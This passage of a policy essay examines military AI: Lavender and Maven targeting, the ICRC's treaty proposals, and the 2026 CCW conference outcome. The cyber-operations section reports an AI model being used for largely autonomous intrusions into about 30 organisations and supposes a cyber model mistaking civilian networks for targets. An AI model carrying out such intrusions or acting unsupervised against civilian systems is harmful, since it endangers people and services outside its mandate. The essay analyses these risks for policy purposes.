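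Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of seconds-long reviews were probably wrong. Citing a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had agreed to accept. If they are right, the main problem was policy rather than psychological bias in individual officers, and an experiment on individual trust could not detect it. The original investigation partly supports their account, since it reported that the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to examine the raw intelligence.

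Anonymous testimony from six insiders is good evidence that a practice existed where they worked, especially when their accounts agree and the military confirms part of them. It cannot establish how common the practice was, how long the average review took or how many people died because of errors. Fortune could not verify the claims. Official assurances that humans decide are similarly limited, because they don't include how long those humans took or what they saw.

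### More targets in less time

Drawing on *+972*'s reporting, The Conversation describes two of the other systems used besides Lavender: Habsora, or "the Gospel", which identifies buildings to bomb, and Where's Daddy?, which alerts the military when a person on Lavender's list returns home, often to their family. Even a correct identification could therefore lead to an attack where the person's relatives were most likely to be.

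Shereshevsky thinks the number of targets AI can produce is a more serious danger than automation bias. IHL permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have often held back simply because they could not find or strike every target. In his illustration, human analysts might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system produces 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. An army could cause far more destruction this way without formally breaking a rule.

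He presents this as theory, and concedes that nobody knows whether armies in such bitter urban wars would destroy much less without the software. Ben Daniel (2026) is more certain. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, he argues that AI helped Israel kill more Palestinians than ever before by generating targets at unprecedented speed, and that it made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. If he is right, the moral buffer worked for a whole institution as well as for individual officers. The experiments on trust did not measure this institutional effect.

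### Decision support in the wars of 2026

For the 2026 war against Iran, the evidence that AI is used in targeting no longer depends on anonymous sources. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot", and that AI could turn work that used to take hours or even days into seconds. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes the statement and describes an earlier test of the Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting software, in which an army corps did with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003.

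Drawing on a Bloomberg report, Kahn and colleagues write that Central Command used Maven extensively against Iran, and that decision support was a key reason US forces could attack thousands of targets in a short time. Ukraine also uses several such systems, including Delta and Kropyva, to combine battlefield data and produce recommendations.

Cooper's statement confirms the acceleration that the ICRC had warned about when it called for decisions at human speed. It does not show that commanders had too little time, because faster analysis can leave more time for judgement if the pace of attacks stays the same. However, the pace of attacks in Iran was also high. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

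By March, a deadly strike on an Iranian school had raised questions about the Pentagon's AI targeting. Outdated intelligence or human error can also lead to such a strike, so the strike alone is not evidence against Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software. Investigators would need to know what the software recommended, what the approving officer saw and how long the review took. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that only recommends targets.

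### Cyber operations

The ICRC's forecast of cyber tools that work largely on their own now has a real example, though in espionage rather than armed conflict. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to break into about 30 organisations. Anthropic said the AI did most of the work and people stepped in at only a few decision points.

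A tool that acts with so little supervision could also do harm by accident. If a military model mistook a civilian network for its target, or for a simulation, it could damage services that people depend on before anyone intervened.

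## What has the ICRC asked for since, and what have states agreed?

In 2019 the ICRC said only that states "may need" new rules for AI in war. Within two years it was calling for a treaty on autonomous weapons, though it has been more cautious about decision support and cyber operations. Many states have since endorsed human judgement in general terms but have not accepted binding limits.

### The call for a treaty

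On 12 May 2021, eight weeks after the edited version of the paper appeared, the ICRC recommended new legally binding rules. They would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon:

- unpredictable weapons, whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain
- weapons designed or used to apply force against people.

Other autonomous weapons would remain legal under four kinds of restriction:

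- **Targets:** for example, only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars.
- **Duration, area and scale:** tight enough for a person to exercise judgement about a specific attack.
- **Situations:** for example, only places without civilians or civilian objects.
- **Human–machine interaction:** effective supervision, and the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

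The restrictions build on the three kinds of control the ICRC had proposed that March, but the bans go further. In 2018 the ICRC had written that ethical concerns might "perhaps" preclude autonomous weapons that target people, and in 2021 it called for a ban on them.

The ICRC's 2021 background paper cites the June 2019 paper in its notes, so the organisation was building on its own earlier work. Evidence of influence on governments is much weaker. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, told Defense One (2021) that many states were likely to "take their cues from the ICRC". He was making a prediction, and a government that later took a similar position may have had other reasons.

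In its 2024 report on the challenges facing IHL, the ICRC made its demands stricter. It changed "should" to "must" in describing what new rules had to do, and it required restrictions that it had given only as examples in 2021. It also called for a limit on the number of strikes a weapon could carry out. It relaxed one point, asking for human supervision and intervention "to the maximum extent feasible". Where people cannot supervise a weapon or intervene, the ICRC said, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself.

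### The legal case for new rules

The ICRC's position paper on autonomous weapons and IHL, first published in October 2025, keeps the 2024 list and explains the law behind it. IHL already prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can aim them at a specific military objective or limit their effects as the law requires. The ICRC argues that a weapon whose output nobody can understand or predict belongs in this category. Its clearest example is software that keeps learning after activation. It has similar doubts about complex swarms, whose collective behaviour a commander could predict only as a set of probabilities.

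The ICRC is less clear about how much machine learning it wants to ban. In its summary, it refers to machine learning that changes how a weapon works after activation. In its final recommendations, it lists weapons that "incorporate machine learning" as likely to be unpredictable. That wording could also include weapons with software that developers train and then freeze before deployment. Treaty negotiators would have to choose between these readings, because the broader one could rule out many weapons that recognise targets from images.

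The paper also strengthens the case against weapons that target people. IHL forbids denial of quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC says a force might break this rule if it sent out a swarm that could not recognise surrendering or unconscious soldiers, because the swarm could be expected to strike many people who were already out of the fight.

Governments could apply many of these limits now through their legal reviews of new weapons. The ICRC wants another review whenever a software change affects how a weapon selects or attacks targets. But it does not think reviews can replace a treaty, because states disagree about what existing law requires.

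The ICRC also argues for a treaty by pointing to earlier limits on weapons. In 1907 states agreed that certain sea mines must become harmless once their users lost control of them. They restricted landmines in 1980 and added rules on fencing, monitoring and operating life in 1996. A year later, most states decided that these rules were not enough and banned anti-personnel mines. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had fielded them, and the ICRC counts that ban among the most successful. Armies kept anti-vehicle mines and lasers for use against equipment, so states could protect people without giving up the technology.

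According to the ICRC, most autonomous weapons operate where there are no civilians, typically against missiles, radars or warships, and a person supervises almost all of them in real time. A treaty based on current practice would therefore require little change from most armies today. But the ICRC reports growing military interest in swarms, a wider range of targets and offensive "loitering munitions", which circle an area before striking. Governments that plan to build such weapons have the strongest reason to resist the treaty.

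### Decision support: guidance, with a few firm limits

For decision-support systems, the ICRC mainly asks armies to apply existing law and adopt better practices. In its 2024 report, it said AI works best with clear goals, good data and a limited set of possible outcomes, as in planning supplies or choosing among available weapons. It considers AI poorly suited to working out why a person is acting a certain way or what an enemy intends.

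The report also describes how errors can spread from one program to another. One program may classify objects in drone footage, a second recommend a weapon and a third predict the enemy's response. If the first mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one, the other two will work from that mistake. Software also cannot fix a targeting policy that is unlawful.

In April 2025 the ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* added 16 preliminary recommendations on decision support. The table groups the main practical ones by stage.

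| Stage | What the ICRC recommends |
|---|---|
| Design | Displays that do not overwhelm users and let them challenge the output; data that represents local civilians; measures against bias |
| Testing and legal review | Tests with realistic civilian behaviour and enemy deception; new tests after significant changes; legal reviews that consider automation bias |
| Use | Specific training; checks against all other reasonably available information; direct contact between detaining authorities and detainees |
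| After use | Reviews of the software's reliability, its users' behaviour and the effects on civilians; a way to suspend a system until developers fix it |

The ICRC says armies must never build decision-support systems into the command and control of nuclear weapons, or feed the systems' target profiles or recommendations directly into weapons that attack people autonomously. The second limit would stop an army from turning an advisory program into part of an autonomous weapon by removing the officer who reads its advice.

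The ICRC also insists that nobody use the software's output as the only basis for a legal assessment. An officer who approves a name without consulting other reasonably available information fails this standard, however long the approval takes. This test is more useful than the one in the 2019 paper because an investigator can check which sources the officer consulted.

The ICRC retains the idea of human speed as "tactical patience", the practice of intentionally slowing down at certain points to leave time for deliberation. It says only that armed forces "should consider" how to preserve this practice, and sets no minimum review time or maximum number of targets per officer. An army could therefore adopt all 16 recommendations and still disagree with the ICRC about whether its officers had enough time to think.

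### Cyber operations: read the existing law broadly first

On cyber operations, the ICRC mainly wants states to interpret existing law in a way that protects civilians. IHL's most detailed protections apply to "attacks", but most wartime cyber operations disable computers or delete data without causing physical damage. The ICRC considers it inadequate to protect civilian objects only against physical damage. Many of the states that have published their views agree that disabling a system can be an attack, while others read the term more narrowly or leave the question open.

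If hackers shut down a civilian power station that supplies a hospital, but broke no equipment, the operation might not count as an "attack" under a narrow interpretation of the term. In that case, the hackers would still have to take constant care to spare civilians, but the detailed rules on proportionality and precautions would not apply. The ICRC says that states will have to develop additional rules if they interpret the law in ways that leave such harm unaddressed.

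The ICRC asked states to consider whether existing law provides enough protection from cyber tools that operate autonomously or whether "additional limits are needed", but it did not propose a ban. It therefore still has no proposals for the "digital autonomous weapons" of the 2019 paper that match its detailed proposals for physical ones.

The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* page on military AI keeps the paper's human-centred approach and its three broad areas of concern, now called autonomous weapons, decision-support systems, and information and communication technologies. The ICRC also uses the page to urge technology companies to assess how armies might use their products. The companies' staff and property are normally civilian, but could lose protection from attack through some kinds of work for an army.

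### Agreement on the words

States had endorsed human judgement before the November 2026 conference. The CCW's expert group called it "essential" in 2019, and in October 2022 a group of 70 states stressed the need for "appropriate control, judgment and involvement" by people when using weapons.

In December 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 78/241, which asked the Secretary-General to collect views on autonomous weapons, including on "the role of humans in the use of force". The ICRC responded with its *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*. Resolution 79/239, adopted on 24 December 2024, covered military AI more widely, affirmed that international law applies to it and recognised the need for a "human-centric" approach. The UN's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) summarised the views states sent in response, without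 treating them as a common position.

"Human-centric" closely resembles the subtitle of the ICRC's paper, but this doesn't prove the paper influenced the resolution. The ICRC says only that it has "similarly advocated" such an approach. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, so a government can support the wording without changing how it builds or uses weapons.

US policy also requires human judgement without adopting the ICRC's limits. The 2023 edition of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons requires weapon designs to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to choose every target, ban autonomous weapons that attack people, or cover decision-support software.

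The US-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) comes closer to the ICRC's advice on decision support. It says states should train personnel to understand the limits of military AI and reduce the risk of automation bias. But the declaration is voluntary and does not specify how long an officer should spend on a recommendation or what other evidence they must check.

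### Six days in Geneva

The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW, held from 16 to 21 November 2026, gave states a chance to turn general agreement into law. In June, the ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026) had urged them to use the conference to launch negotiations on a new protocol, an additional treaty under the convention. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed such negotiations before the meeting.

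Russia objected to the agenda on the first day of the conference, and the United States then proposed spending five years on voluntary guidelines, according to NPR. Even so, early in the week a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single government could block the proposal.

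*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the drafting, showing how the text changed as treaty supporters tried to keep Russia and the United States on board.

| Time | Text under discussion | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | The starting point |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | States disputed both the task and its legal form |
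| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | It would mainly specify and codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | The result no longer had to be binding |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | The commitment to negotiate and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had gone |

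Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that criticised the outcome, and part of this drafting took place in private. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News independently confirms that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules.

### Why states disagree

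The United States still holds that existing IHL is enough and that autonomy can help armies obey it. Voluntary guidelines fit that view because they would help states apply existing rules without ruling out weapons that might prove more precise. Russia has also argued in UN debates that existing IHL is sufficient. In Geneva, its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised the delegation to agree to any negotiations.

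Governments also have a strategic reason, which they seldom state as openly. NPR observes that no country wants to come second in the race to develop new weapons. The ICRC similarly says that some military powers are reluctant to give up landmines before their potential adversaries do.

Supporters think delay is the greater danger. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy." In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC's president jointly called on states to conclude negotiations by 2026. Just before the conference, the ICRC asked for binding rules within a year. Pope Leo XIV has also urged quick action, before these weapons become too common to regulate easily.

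The supporters have the better argument on legal clarity, because states disagree about when an attack begins and which autonomous weapons existing law already prohibits. The American argument about precision is harder to dismiss, since a badly drafted ban could prohibit a weapon that would have spared civilians. But the ICRC's proposal would allow autonomous weapons against military equipment, so this objection mainly concerns systems that use machine learning and weapons that target people.

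### After the conference

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", but acknowledged that people could view it optimistically or pessimistically. The agreement keeps the United States and Russia in the talks, and a binding protocol remains possible, though either country can still veto one in 2028. The agreement covers only autonomous weapons, so it does not limit software that recommends targets to an officer.

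The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and repeated its call for binding rules. On 24 November its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no weapon or technology should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control" (ICRC, 2026).

States that want a treaty could now negotiate one outside the CCW. The ICRC had already said it would support a binding instrument in whichever forum states chose. Most states took this route with landmines, adopting the 1997 ban in a separate treaty after the CCW's restrictions had disappointed them. The ICRC says the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions have reduced production and use even by countries that never joined. But it warns that some members now treat such treaties as peacetime commitments they can abandon when a threat grows.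 A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could avoid a Russian or American veto, but it would bind neither country unless it joined.
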